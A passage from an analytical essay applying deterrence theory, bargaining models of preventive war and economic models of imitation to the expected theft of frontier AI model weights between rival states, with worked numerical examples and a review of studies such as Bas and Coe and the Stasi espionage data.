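Without theft, B may be the state with the closing window. If A is pulling ahead, B becomes less able to resist it each month, so sabotage may look better now than later. Theft reverses this by making B the rising state. It also gives B a stake in A's success, because an attack that ruined M's training would deprive B of the model it hoped to steal.

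A's haste could undo this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in each month when A alone has M, there is a 3% chance that A uses it to subjugate B. The risk over twelve months is 31%, but theft shortens the period to six months and reduces the risk to 17%. Suppose also that sabotage would remove the danger but carry a 25% chance of a war that B considers just as bad. B then prefers sabotage if it can't steal M, but prefers to wait if it can. If the July deadline makes A hurry and raises the monthly chance to 6%, the risk over six months is 31% again, and B goes back to preferring sabotage. With a six-month period, B makes this switch once the monthly chance passes about 4.7%.

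These are averages over the whole period, and B's view may change during it. A failed theft in May would leave B facing another eight months of A's monopoly. If B learned that A was about to secure its networks, B would also have a deadline of its own, since it would have to steal M before A secured them.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

One influential proposal relies on B's motive for sabotage to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly degrading a training run and go as far as physically damaging data centres. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none makes the attempt.

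In Van Evera's terms, this sabotage would be preventive action by a state with a window of vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would feel threatened whether or not the leader kept control of its AI, because a leader in control could dominate them and an uncontrolled AI could endanger everyone.

Theft would only partly substitute for sabotage. It would give B a share of A's advantage with less risk of war than an attack on A's data centres. But it would not reduce the danger that A loses control of its AI, and it would add a second state that might lose control of the same model. If M can do AI research and B is short of chips, B may still fall behind A after the theft. B would then have to steal the next model too, or reconsider sabotage.

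Relying on theft is also risky for B because it can steal the finished model only after the chance to sabotage the training run has passed. If B lets the run succeed and then fails to steal the weights, it has missed its best chance for quiet sabotage and would be left with more visible attacks on the data centres where M runs.

A spy who has got into A's network may be able to sabotage A's models as well as steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can secure their models against a superpower, and think that trying would increase the risk of escalation. If A shut out spies, it would also shut out the least violent kinds of sabotage, leaving a frightened rival with fewer options short of bombing. This is a reason to tolerate some theft even if theft doesn't make the race less intense, but it applies only if B is willing to attack a data centre.

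### Criticisms of MAIM

Deterrence usually depends on a line that both sides can recognise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks the clear line that MAD had. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step, and no particular step is obviously a bid for dominance. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, adds that the deterring state must be credibly committed to its response. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

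The threat may not be believable either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Their case is more convincing for bombing than for covert sabotage, which might need to spoil only one training run. If B had already stolen M, it would also know a good deal about A's progress, but it would have less reason to attack.

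They also object that a state could defeat the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked and then using it to block the attack. If that is possible, the prospect of sabotage gives A another reason to hurry. Expected theft would add to that pressure, since A would have to finish before B copied or wrecked its work.

Their most serious charge is that MAIM would create first-strike instability. Each side would watch the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because each side could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by going first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to carry out a successful first strike.

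In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to some of the critics. They answered the suggestion that governments might lack the foresight to act against a racing rival by saying that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. They also denied that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they regard a bid for dominance as close to an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. These answers make it more plausible that states would prepare sabotage, but they don't show that states which had prepared it wouldn't misread each other.

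Several of the critics prefer to make AI programmes harder to disrupt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Under his proposal, each would also disperse and protect its own data centres and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, and traces the danger to the expectation that the first state with AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

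Resilience would reduce the gain from a first strike, but A would still expect B to steal M. Mazarr responds to that problem by arguing that advanced AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, and that many of its benefits will take years to turn into real power. If so, six months of sole possession would give A little it could use against B, and A would have little reason to hurry. But Mazarr accepts that governments act on what they believe, and that leaders who expected a sudden and decisive advantage might still be tempted to attack.

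## Bargaining models of war when a weapon is expected to spread

Whether A would attack to protect six months as the only side with M depends partly on what B could offer it to stay at peace. War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes can't.

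Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 points. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. So A can expect 60 points from war and B can expect 20. Any division that gives A between 60 and 80 points leaves both better off than war. Fearon showed that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree on one.

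The first is that each side has secrets and a motive to mislead. A may know that M has found flaws in B's air defences. If A proves this by describing the flaws, B will repair them. If A merely asserts it, B may suspect a bluff and offer too little, because a weaker A would say the same thing.

The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. B may offer A 65 points a year forever, but once B also has M, it can threaten war on better terms and demand a new division. Both states would like B to be able to guarantee that it won't. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both also know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was strong enough to break it.

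Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that private information explains long wars poorly. He traced several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Preventive wars are the obvious case, but he included first strikes too. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a state that holds back when its opponent could strike first gives its opponent the advantage all at once. Theft is a likely source of rapid shifts. B's own research might take a year to close the gap with A, while a stolen copy of M could close it as soon as B got it running.

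### Bas and Coe's model

In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model this problem for weapons that spread from one state to another. Their model fits AI theft fairly well because it includes espionage among the ways a weapon can spread. They assume that B is at least as likely to get a weapon after A has it as before, since B then knows that the weapon works and can try to steal it.

Two states divide benefits that arrive in every period. In each period, one of them proposes a division. The other can accept it, reject it and keep the existing division, or go to war. If there is no war, chance determines whether the weapon spreads, and in the next period the other state makes the proposal. A war ends the game. The winner gets all the benefits from then on, and both states suffer losses from the destruction in that period and every later one.

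Bas and Coe assume that neither state can change the odds that the weapon spreads. They defend this by arguing that the weapon is worth acquiring for the state that wants it, and that neither side can monitor the other well enough to enforce a ban. They also assume that A can't make up for the loss of its monopoly by building more ordinary weapons, because they think these won't offset a new weapon that matters enough to cause a war.

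Once both states have the weapon, nothing more will change, so they settle on a division that reflects their strength and never fight. The dangerous period is when only A has it. B can try to compensate A for the coming shift, but the most it can offer is the whole stream of benefits until it gets the weapon. A goes to war if even this isn't enough, which happens when

p₁ − c_A + [δλ/(1 − δ)] × (p₁ − p₂ − c_A − c_B) > 1

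Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p₂ is its chance once B has it too. The costs of war per period are c_A for A and c_B for B. The chance that B gets the weapon in any period is λ, and δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 in the next period.

A fights only if the bracket on the right is positive, which requires the fall in its chance of winning, p₁ − p₂, to be larger than the two states' combined costs. Even a huge shift doesn't cause war if λ is close to zero, because A then expects to keep its monopoly for a long time. This differs from earlier models, in which everyone knew exactly when power would shift.

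Bas and Coe conclude that a state with a new weapon is more likely to fight when the expected shift is large, likely and durable. Expected theft makes the shift more likely but has less effect on its size and durability. Its size depends on what A can do with M that it can't do once B has M, and its durability depends on how soon A builds something better.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, it is June 2030 and A knows that B will have M running in July. The two states dispute a stake that yields 1 point a month, and each month's delay reduces a benefit's value by 1%, so one point a month forever is worth 100 points today. A's probability of winning a war is 0.7 now and 0.5 after the theft. If the states are at peace after the theft, each holds half the stake.

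To keep the peace, B can at most give A everything in June. A then gets 1 point in June and half a point a month from July, which is worth 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 in total. War in June is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, minus A's losses from fighting. A therefore does better by going to war if those losses are less than 19.5 points, nearly a fifth of the value of everything the two states dispute.

The example leaves out a part of Bas and Coe's model in which B would also want to avoid a war after the theft, and A could use this to keep slightly more than half the stake. That makes peace more attractive to A. If war did equal damage to both states, A would do better by fighting only if that damage were below about 9.8 points each.

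The result is very sensitive to the size of the shift and to how long each side's gains last.

| Change to the example | War pays if it costs A less than |
|---|---|
| No change | 19.5 |
| A's chance of winning in June is 0.55 | 4.5 |
| After six months of parity, A has a better model and holds 70% of the stake again | 0.9 |
| Victory keeps B behind for only 24 months | 3.8 |

In the last row, war gives A an average of 0.7 points a month for 24 months and half a point a month after that. This is worth 54.3 points, only 3.8 more than peace. Most of the 19.5 points in the original example came from the assumption that winning a war would keep B behind forever.

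In the third row, the leader keeps moving ahead. If A expects to have a better model by January, losing its monopoly on M is a temporary setback and hardly a reason for war. The loss would matter more if A expected B to steal each new model as well.

### When the theft is months away

Now suppose that it is January, A still expects B to have M in July, and a war would reduce A's payoff by 18 points. Fighting is worth 70 − 18 = 52 points to A whether it fights now or in June. If A waits, it needs only 0.52 points a month in the meantime to do as well as it would by fighting at once. B can easily give up that much, so both prefer to put off the war.

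In June, however, B can offer A at most 50.5, and A attacks. If the theft were due a year later, A would attack in June 2031 instead. A longer window with a known end only postpones the choice between war and parity. In January, B would be willing to promise never to steal M, because even half the stake is worth more to it than a 30% chance of winning a war, but A couldn't check that B was keeping the promise.

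The outcome is different if B catches up gradually through its own research. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls in equal steps from 0.7 in January to 0.5 in July, and that B again offers A everything until then. In January, A prefers war only if it costs less than 17.1 points, and by June that limit has fallen to 2.8. If war costs 18 points, A never fights. A's advantage is gone by July in both cases, but with theft A still has all of it in June and is about to lose it, which is the kind of rapid shift that Powell described.

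### When nobody knows the date

A real leader wouldn't know when the theft was coming. Suppose instead that B has a one-in-six chance each month of getting M. A will still have M to itself for six months on average, as before, but it can never be sure that parity will come the next month. If B gives up the whole stake until it succeeds, peace is worth 52.9 points to A. A war that takes 18 points from A is worth only 52, so A doesn't fight in January or, for the same reasons, in any later month before the theft.

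| Chance each month that B gets M | Average time A is alone with M | War pays below, if victory lasts | War pays below, if victory lasts 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 month | 19.5 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 months | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 6 | 6 months | 17.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 12 | 12 months | 14.6 | Never |
| 1 in 50 | 50 months | 3.2 | Never |

"Never" means that A would prefer peace even if war cost it nothing. If victory would be lasting, this is also true once the monthly chance of theft falls below about 1.5%.

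Uncertainty about when the theft will happen can also make war start sooner. At a cost of 18, a leader that faces a one-in-three chance of theft each month attacks immediately, because any month might be the last in which it has the advantage. If it knew the theft was exactly three months away, it would wait two months before attacking.

The lower rows depend on B making enormous concessions while it waits. Few governments would give up everything they dispute with a rival for a year. If B refused to let A have more than half, peace would be worth only 50, and a lasting victory would be worthwhile at any cost below 20, no matter how unlikely the theft was. B does have some reason to be generous if it expects to steal M, because it only has to make concessions until then.

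In practice, B's odds of success may rise over time as its spies work their way further into A's networks. Bas and Coe find that rising odds strengthen the case for war. A may put off fighting while the odds are low and attack when they are high. B may then succeed before A attacks, which Bas and Coe think may help explain why the United States never attacked the Soviet nuclear programme.

It also gives B a reason to hide its progress. If A could observe that progress, it would attack just before B succeeded. If A can see nothing, it has to spread its estimate of when B will succeed over many months, and the danger may never look urgent enough in any one month to prompt an attack. B can't reassure A by claiming to have made little progress, because it would say that whether or not it was true. To be believed, B would have to let A inspect its programme, which a state is unlikely to do when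 the programme consists of spying on A.

By this reasoning, better intelligence about B's spies could make war more likely. A report that B was about to copy M would put A in the same position as in June. But it would also give A the chance to cut off the spies' access. That response is much less drastic than war, and Bas and Coe's model doesn't include it.

### When the rival may not be trying

Bas and Coe assume that B always tries to get the weapon and that A knows this. Debs and Monteiro (2014) drop that assumption in *Known Unknowns*. In their model, a state decides in secret whether to start a weapons programme. If it does, its rival may or may not find evidence of the programme. The rival then chooses whether to attack before the weapon is ready.

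In an invented example, a weapon is worth 20 points to the state that gets it, and its rival loses the same amount. The programme to build it costs 5 points, and a war would destroy 10. The rival attacks whenever it finds evidence of a programme, since losing 20 points is worse than a war. If the rival would find evidence at least 75% of the time, a programme would succeed too rarely to justify its cost, so the state doesn't start one and there is no war.

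If the rival would detect a programme only half the time, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the state never started a programme, the rival would stop worrying, and a programme would be worth starting. In equilibrium, the state starts one two times in three, and a rival that finds no evidence still attacks half the time. The chance of war is 67%, and a quarter of these wars are mistakes, fought against a state with no programme. Raising the chance of detection to 70% reduces the chance of war only to 62%, but reduces the share of mistaken wars to 6%.

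Better intelligence makes war less likely in this model and can make it more likely in Bas and Coe's. This is because the prospect of detection can deter B from trying in this model, whereas Bas and Coe assume that B tries regardless. A nuclear weapons programme is expensive, so a good chance of discovery may deter it. Trying to steal a model is cheap by comparison. If the programme in the example cost 1 point instead of 5, A would need to detect it 95% of the time to deter it. Most leaders would assume that their rivals were trying to steal from them, so Bas and Coe's assumption fits AI better.

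Debs and Monteiro also assume that a state always has time to attack after it finds the evidence and before the weapon arrives. A might discover a theft only after the files had gone. In the example with invented dates, it would then have two months before B got M running, and might spend some of that time working out which files B had taken.

### How likely is a war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to AGI without a formal model. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four main variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different ways of preventing it would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*).

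The first three conditions have close counterparts in Bas and Coe's model. The fourth matters because the model assumes that B will use its new strength to demand as much as it can, whereas governments don't fear every state that catches up with them. For example, if Britain matched American AI next year, few people in Washington would consider bombing it. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so a leader could meet the fourth condition without expecting an invasion.

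They think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Conversely, Clark stresses that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it still has time to catch up.

Expected theft complicates the point about lasting advantages. It gives B a reason to wait, but it may also give A a reason to use force. A's advantage would soon disappear if A did nothing, but A may believe the advantage would last if it could keep M from B.

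Burdette and Demelash conclude that a state is more likely to use force to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They are comparing two small risks, so the larger one could still be very small. Their working paper compared the chances of preventive war, while the later version compares the chances of preventive attacks, which might be limited and not lead to war.

Bas and Coe's model may explain this difference in risk. They find that states are less likely to fight over a weapon nobody has yet if they know little about what it will do. Most new weapons change the balance of power only slightly, so a government with no better information would expect the next one to do the same. Once A has AGI, it can see what the technology does and estimate what it would lose by sharing it.

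In the same model, B may instead attack first, before A has the weapon, if both sides already know that the weapon will be powerful and that A is much more likely to get it first. B has even more reason to attack if it expects A to start a war later to protect its monopoly. This possibility is missing from earlier models because they were built on the assumption that power would always shift in the same direction. For AI, it means that a leader's readiness to fight for its monopoly could provoke an attack before the monopoly exists.

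In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

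### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argued that AGI probably won't let a state (A) conquer a nuclear-armed rival (B). To do so safely, A would have to destroy almost all of B's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from arriving. Destroying them would involve thousands of uncertain steps that A could never test together. A defense would have to work against missiles that change course unpredictably, decoys, and any bombs B had already smuggled into A's cities.

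Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. M would make A stronger but no more willing to lose its cities.

In the worked example, this lowers the 0.7 and raises the cost of war. At 0.55, war is worthwhile only if its cost is below 4.5 points when victory is permanent, or below 0.6 when victory lasts 24 months. The cost of a nuclear exchange would far exceed either threshold, so even a modest risk of one would rule out an attack. The argument is weaker for disputes over territory that neither side considers vital. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize such territory, and that a state might gain a large temporary advantage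 if it alone could disable its enemy's communications.

His argument also applies to governments only if they believe it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A leader that wrongly thought M could disarm B would use a value of about 0.7 in its own calculation. It might also be wrong about the cost.

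### Could war stop the theft?

A state that wants to stop a nuclear programme can bomb the plants that produce the fissile material, but A has no comparable target to attack if it wants to prevent theft. B's hackers need only ordinary computers and can work from almost anywhere, and A may not know which of its own employees are working for B.

A could instead attack the data centres where B would run M. This would lengthen the time between theft and parity, but B would still have the weights, or could still steal them, and would be waiting for new chips. The 24-month row in the worked example is therefore closer to what A could expect than the row for permanent victory. Attacking again every two years would hardly help, because A would still have to lose less than about 4.2 points in each attack.

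Bas and Coe assume that war settles the matter permanently, which makes fighting look more useful than it would if war only delayed the weapon's spread. They considered adding limited attacks that only temporarily reduce the odds of a state getting the weapon, but left them out because such attacks would happen for the same reasons as wars. Debs and Monteiro include wars that delay a programme for a limited number of periods. In their model, for a given amount of destruction, a war is harder to justify when the delay is shorter.

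Leventoğlu and Slantchev object more generally that theories based on the commitment problem don't explain how fighting solves it. If B will break its promises when it is strong, it can also break the promises that end the war. Conquering B or replacing its government might solve the problem, but B's nuclear weapons make both very dangerous.

War could also leave A worse off than the theft would. The theft would end only A's monopoly, but if A bombed B's data centres, B might bomb A's in return, and A could lose the use of M altogether.

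These objections are weaker for small, secret attacks. Suppose that A could damage B's computing through a cyberattack and delay parity by six months. In the worked example, A would gain from this if its own losses were less than about 0.7 points, or three weeks of the disputed benefits. Its losses might be that small if B couldn't prove who was responsible. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter with threats of retaliation for this reason. A leader under pressure from expected theft is therefore more likely to try repeated sabotage than open war, although B might respond with something more severe than sabotage.

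## Economic models and measurements of races in which the winner is copied

Companies that expect rivals to copy their products can change how much they spend on research and how soon they start selling, but they can't attack the rivals. Economists have modelled these decisions since the 1960s, and their models mostly support the view that copying makes a race less intense. But a small addition to the same arithmetic shows why a developer with a short lead might skip safety tests.

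### What an inventor can keep

An invention is information, which may be expensive to discover but costs very little to pass on. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why this makes it hard for inventors to profit from their work. Anyone who buys the information can reproduce it and compete with them. They can keep it to themselves, but others may be better able to use it. Patents only partly help, because using an invention reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next jobs.

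Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. A spillover is a benefit from one party's research that reaches others without payment. In one of Arrow's examples, elaborate tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge others for using the metal this way. But the discovery may also give another inventor the idea of testing chemically related metals, and no law could be subtle enough to let the discoverer charge for that idea.

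Arrow concluded that private firms will probably do too little research, because they can't capture much of its value to others. Once a discovery exists, though, society does best if everyone can use it for free, so protecting inventors from copying also has a downside.

Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that 17 industrial innovations had an estimated median rate of return of 56% for society as a whole and 25% for the firm that paid for the work. Two later studies, each covering 20 innovations, estimated returns of 70% and 99% for society and 36% and 24% for the firms. The firms did well even though much of the benefit went to others. But society's return includes customers' gains, so these figures don't show how much of the benefit went to rivals.

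### The value of coming first

Suppose a new product earns M a year for the only firm that has it. The firm that loses the race copies the product L years later and earns nothing from it until then. After that, both firms earn the same amount from it, so the advantage of coming first is M a year for L years.

Profits that arrive later are worth less today. At a discount rate of r, a payment t years from now is worth e^(−rt) times its face value. Adding up the payments from the start to year L gives the value of winning rather than losing:

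M(1 − e^(−rL))/r

Let M be 100 and r be 10%. Coming first is worth 1,000 if nobody ever copies the product, about 393 if a copy arrives after five years, and about 49 if it arrives after six months. Shortening the lead from five years to six months therefore reduces the value of coming first by about seven-eighths.

Economists have studied how much firms would spend to win such a prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for their research at the start. A firm that pays more is likely to finish sooner, but luck also matters, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) keeps the other assumptions but has firms pay for research until one of them succeeds. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they build data centres in advance and pay salaries for as long as the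 race lasts.

The table applies both models to the prizes of 393 and 49, using invented numbers for the research. A firm must quadruple its spending to double its speed, and a firm that spends 100 (or 100 a year in Lee and Wilde's version) takes two years on average. Once the copy arrives, competition eliminates both firms' profits.

| | Each firm's spending if it pays at the start | Each firm's spending if it pays until someone succeeds |
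|---|---|---|
| Two firms, copy after five years | 48 | 50 a year |
| Two firms, copy after six months | 6 | 1 a year |
| Three firms, copy after five years | 41 | 65 a year |

Early copying greatly reduces spending in both versions, and it also delays the invention. When firms pay at the start, the average wait for the first success rises from 17 months to 51. This is the commercial form of the calming argument, and it holds whichever of the two models is closer to the truth.

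When a third firm joins a race between two, each of the original two spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. In Loury's, the new firm reduces the others' chances of winning without reducing their costs. In Lee and Wilde's, a slow firm with only one rival has a good chance of winning eventually and can save money by not hurrying, but this gets riskier as more rivals join. In both models, the first success comes sooner with three firms than with two. This matters for AI because a state that could never have built M might steal it and use it to join the race for the next model.

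Loury also found that competing firms spend more than would be best for them as a group, because part of what each firm gains by hurrying comes at the others' expense. This is a reason to expect too much research, whereas Arrow worried about too little. If haste in AI is also dangerous, it could be better for the winner to keep somewhat less of the gains from its innovation.

### Less time for testing

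The same formula is less reassuring about what the winner does next. Suppose the winner's product has a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw that would destroy it as soon as sales begin. A three-month test would find the flaw and let the winner fix it. The rival will have its copy on a fixed date whether or not the winner runs the test, and after that the winner's product earns nothing.

With a five-year lead, a firm that tests first earns profits from month 3 to month 60, worth 369 today. A firm that sells at once has an 80% chance of earning 393, or an expected 315, so it should test. With a six-month lead, testing leaves only three months of profits, worth 24. Selling at once is worth 80% of 49, or 39, so the firm should sell without testing.

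Ignoring discounting, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the product has the flaw is larger than the fraction of the lead that the test uses up. The chance of a flaw is 20%, and a three-month test uses up 5% of a five-year lead but half of a six-month lead. With these numbers, a three-month test is worthwhile only if the lead is longer than about 16 months. A firm with a six-month lead would accept a test of five weeks at most.

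Expected copying therefore makes firms spend less on winning, but it also makes the winner less careful.

The result for the winner depends on three assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

| | Value of testing first | Value of selling at once |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year lead | 369 | 315 |
| Six-month lead | 24 | 39 |
| Six-month lead that starts only at release | 48 | 39 |
| Six-month lead, then profits of 20 a year after the copy | 214 | 191 |
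| Six-month lead, and a failure costs the firm another 100 | 24 | 19 |

In the third row, the rival can start copying only when the product goes on sale, perhaps because it has to buy one and take it apart. The test then delays the copy too, so the firm loses only a little interest on its delayed profits, and the test is profitable however short the lead is. Distillation usually works this way, because the copier needs access to the model's answers. A spy inside the developer's network can take the weights during testing, so the theft of unreleased models gives developers a stronger reason to cut tests short than distillation does.

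In the fourth row, the firm still earns something after the rival has the product, and a flaw would destroy that income too. Testing is therefore profitable if the firm expects to keep more than about 8 a year. In the last row, a failure does further damage to the firm, for example through lawsuits, and testing is profitable once that damage exceeds about 75. Damage to people who can't sue would not affect a purely commercial decision.

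The formula also spreads the value of the lead evenly over time. Suppose instead that all of the value comes from a single four-month project that works only if it is finished before rivals catch up. A developer with a five-year lead can test for three months and still complete the project. A developer with a six-month lead can't do both, because testing would leave only three months for the project. It can still complete the project if it skips the test, so coming first is worth nearly as much as it was with the longer lead. In this case, expecting to be copied makes the winner less careful but does little to reduce the incentive to race.

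### Why copying may not discourage research

Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, studied firms that spend money to lower their costs. Spillovers weaken each firm's incentive to spend, because its rivals benefit too. But they also make any given improvement cheaper for the industry, because firms don't all have to pay for the same discovery. Lower research spending therefore doesn't necessarily slow progress. This is a reason to doubt that theft will slow down AI, since a follower that steals M can use its chips for something other than repeating A's work.

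A thief also needs to understand what it has stolen. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly so that they can use other people's discoveries, an ability known as absorptive capacity. If using those discoveries takes a lot of expertise, spillovers can lead a firm to do more research of its own. The prospect of stealing M gives B a reason to hire and train engineers who could run it and build on it, and those engineers would also make B a stronger competitor.

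An inventor whose work is copied may still profit from something the copier can't copy. In an influential 1986 paper, David Teece used the term "complementary assets" for the other things a firm needs to make money from an invention, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. In AI, the most important are probably chips.

Suppose A has most of the world's chips, B copies M six months after A invents it, and A still earns 80 a year from M after that. Inventing M is then worth 810 to A, of which 49 comes from the first six months and 761 from the years after. If B invented M first and A copied it six months later, A would still get the 761, so inventing it first adds only 49. Although M is worth a lot to A, A therefore has little reason to race for it.

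An AI company that expects to keep most of its customers after a theft is in a similar position, so the risk of theft needn't put off its investors. By the arithmetic in the previous section, such a company should also be willing to test its models, because a disaster would cost it far more than losing a few months' sales.

A firm that already has a leading product has another reason to continue its research after a theft. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. Suppose A earns 100 a year from M and could earn 150 from a better model that would replace it, a gain of 50. If B has copied M and A's earnings from it have fallen to 10, the gain rises to 140.

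Arrow used the first half of this argument to explain why monopolists may be slow to innovate. The second half means that losing M could make A work harder on its next model, if B can't steal that one as quickly. This is a commercial counterpart of the earlier scenario in which a government secures an AI company only after a theft.

### How much copying costs firms

How quickly and cheaply firms can copy each other varies a lot. In a 1981 study, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner examined 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. For each product, they compared the innovator's costs with the cost of legally imitating it, from the first research to the start of production and marketing. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates by the innovating firm.

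In his later summary, Mansfield reports that imitation cost 65% as much as innovation on average and took 70% as long. For about half of the products, the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%. Imitating one product in seven cost at least as much as inventing it, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that wasn't in any patent. Patents delayed imitators less than one might expect, as rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

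Most of the firms that launched these products expected to make money even if imitators appeared within a few years. This is some evidence that ordinary copying doesn't stop innovation. But an imitator that needs 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its money is a much smaller threat than a spy who can copy finished weights in a few hours. The 65% includes factories and equipment, though, and a thief of AI models would still have to pay for chips and data centres.

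The time figure measures how long the imitator worked, counting from the start of its own research, not how far behind the innovator it finished. If the innovator needed five years, the average imitator needed three and a half, but the imitator might have started long before the innovator's product went on sale.

Firms' own accounts of how they protect their inventions are more worrying for an AI leader. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey sent to managers of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States, which received 1,478 replies. The managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had protected effectively. For new products, secrecy and lead time scored highest, at just over 50% each, and patents scored lowest. For new manufacturing processes, which outsiders rarely see, secrecy was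 clearly the most effective.

Theft would weaken the two protections these firms relied on most, because it ends the secrecy of whatever the thief takes and shortens the firm's lead. The firms also reported some protection from their manufacturing, sales and service operations, which a thief can't download. Cohen and colleagues found that firms that got good protection from these operations tended to get it from lead time too, and took this as support for Teece's argument.

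The survey counted innovations without weighting them by value. Secrecy might protect only a tenth of a firm's inventions, but that tenth could earn most of its profits. The answers also reflect what managers believed, mostly about competition with other companies. Still, secrecy had apparently become much more important. In a similar survey in 1983, it wasn't among the top two protections for new products in any of 33 comparable industries. By 1994 it was among the top two in 24 of them.

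### What East Germany gained by spying

Theft by a government is closer to the AI case, and one study has measured it unusually well. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated how much the East German economy gained from its spies in the West between 1970 and 1989. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of what its informants sent, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck.

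An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data in detail. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, each with a date, a source and several keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industrial sectors. They tested whether East German productivity caught up faster in sectors that had recently received more information. They measured productivity as how much a sector produced from given amounts of labour and capital.

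A simple comparison could mislead if the Stasi spied mainly for industries that the government was helping in other ways. Glitz and Meyersson therefore controlled for each sector's own research, roughly measured by patent applications. In some tests they used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and in others they studied what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. They also found no effect of the spying on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, which should have gained nothing from it.

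By one estimate, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without East Germany's spying. An industry at half the West German level would instead have been at about 43%. This gain was substantial, but it took two decades and thousands of informants, and East Germany remained far behind.

Two of Glitz and Meyersson's findings suggest that a thief could gain more from stealing AI. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and a leading model's weights would be an extreme example of one. The benefit was also larger in sectors already closer to the West German frontier, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. A rival already close behind the AI leader would be well prepared to use what it steals.

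Computers and electronics show the limits of stolen designs. The sector accounted for about two-thirds of the information that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry, yet its West German workers produced, on average over the period, about seven times as much as its East German workers. In November 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered some of these between May and September 1988, at least 18 months later. The company still had to make the chips, which took equipment and skills that informants could not supply. Stolen weights are useful sooner because they already work, but only to a state with enough chips to run them.

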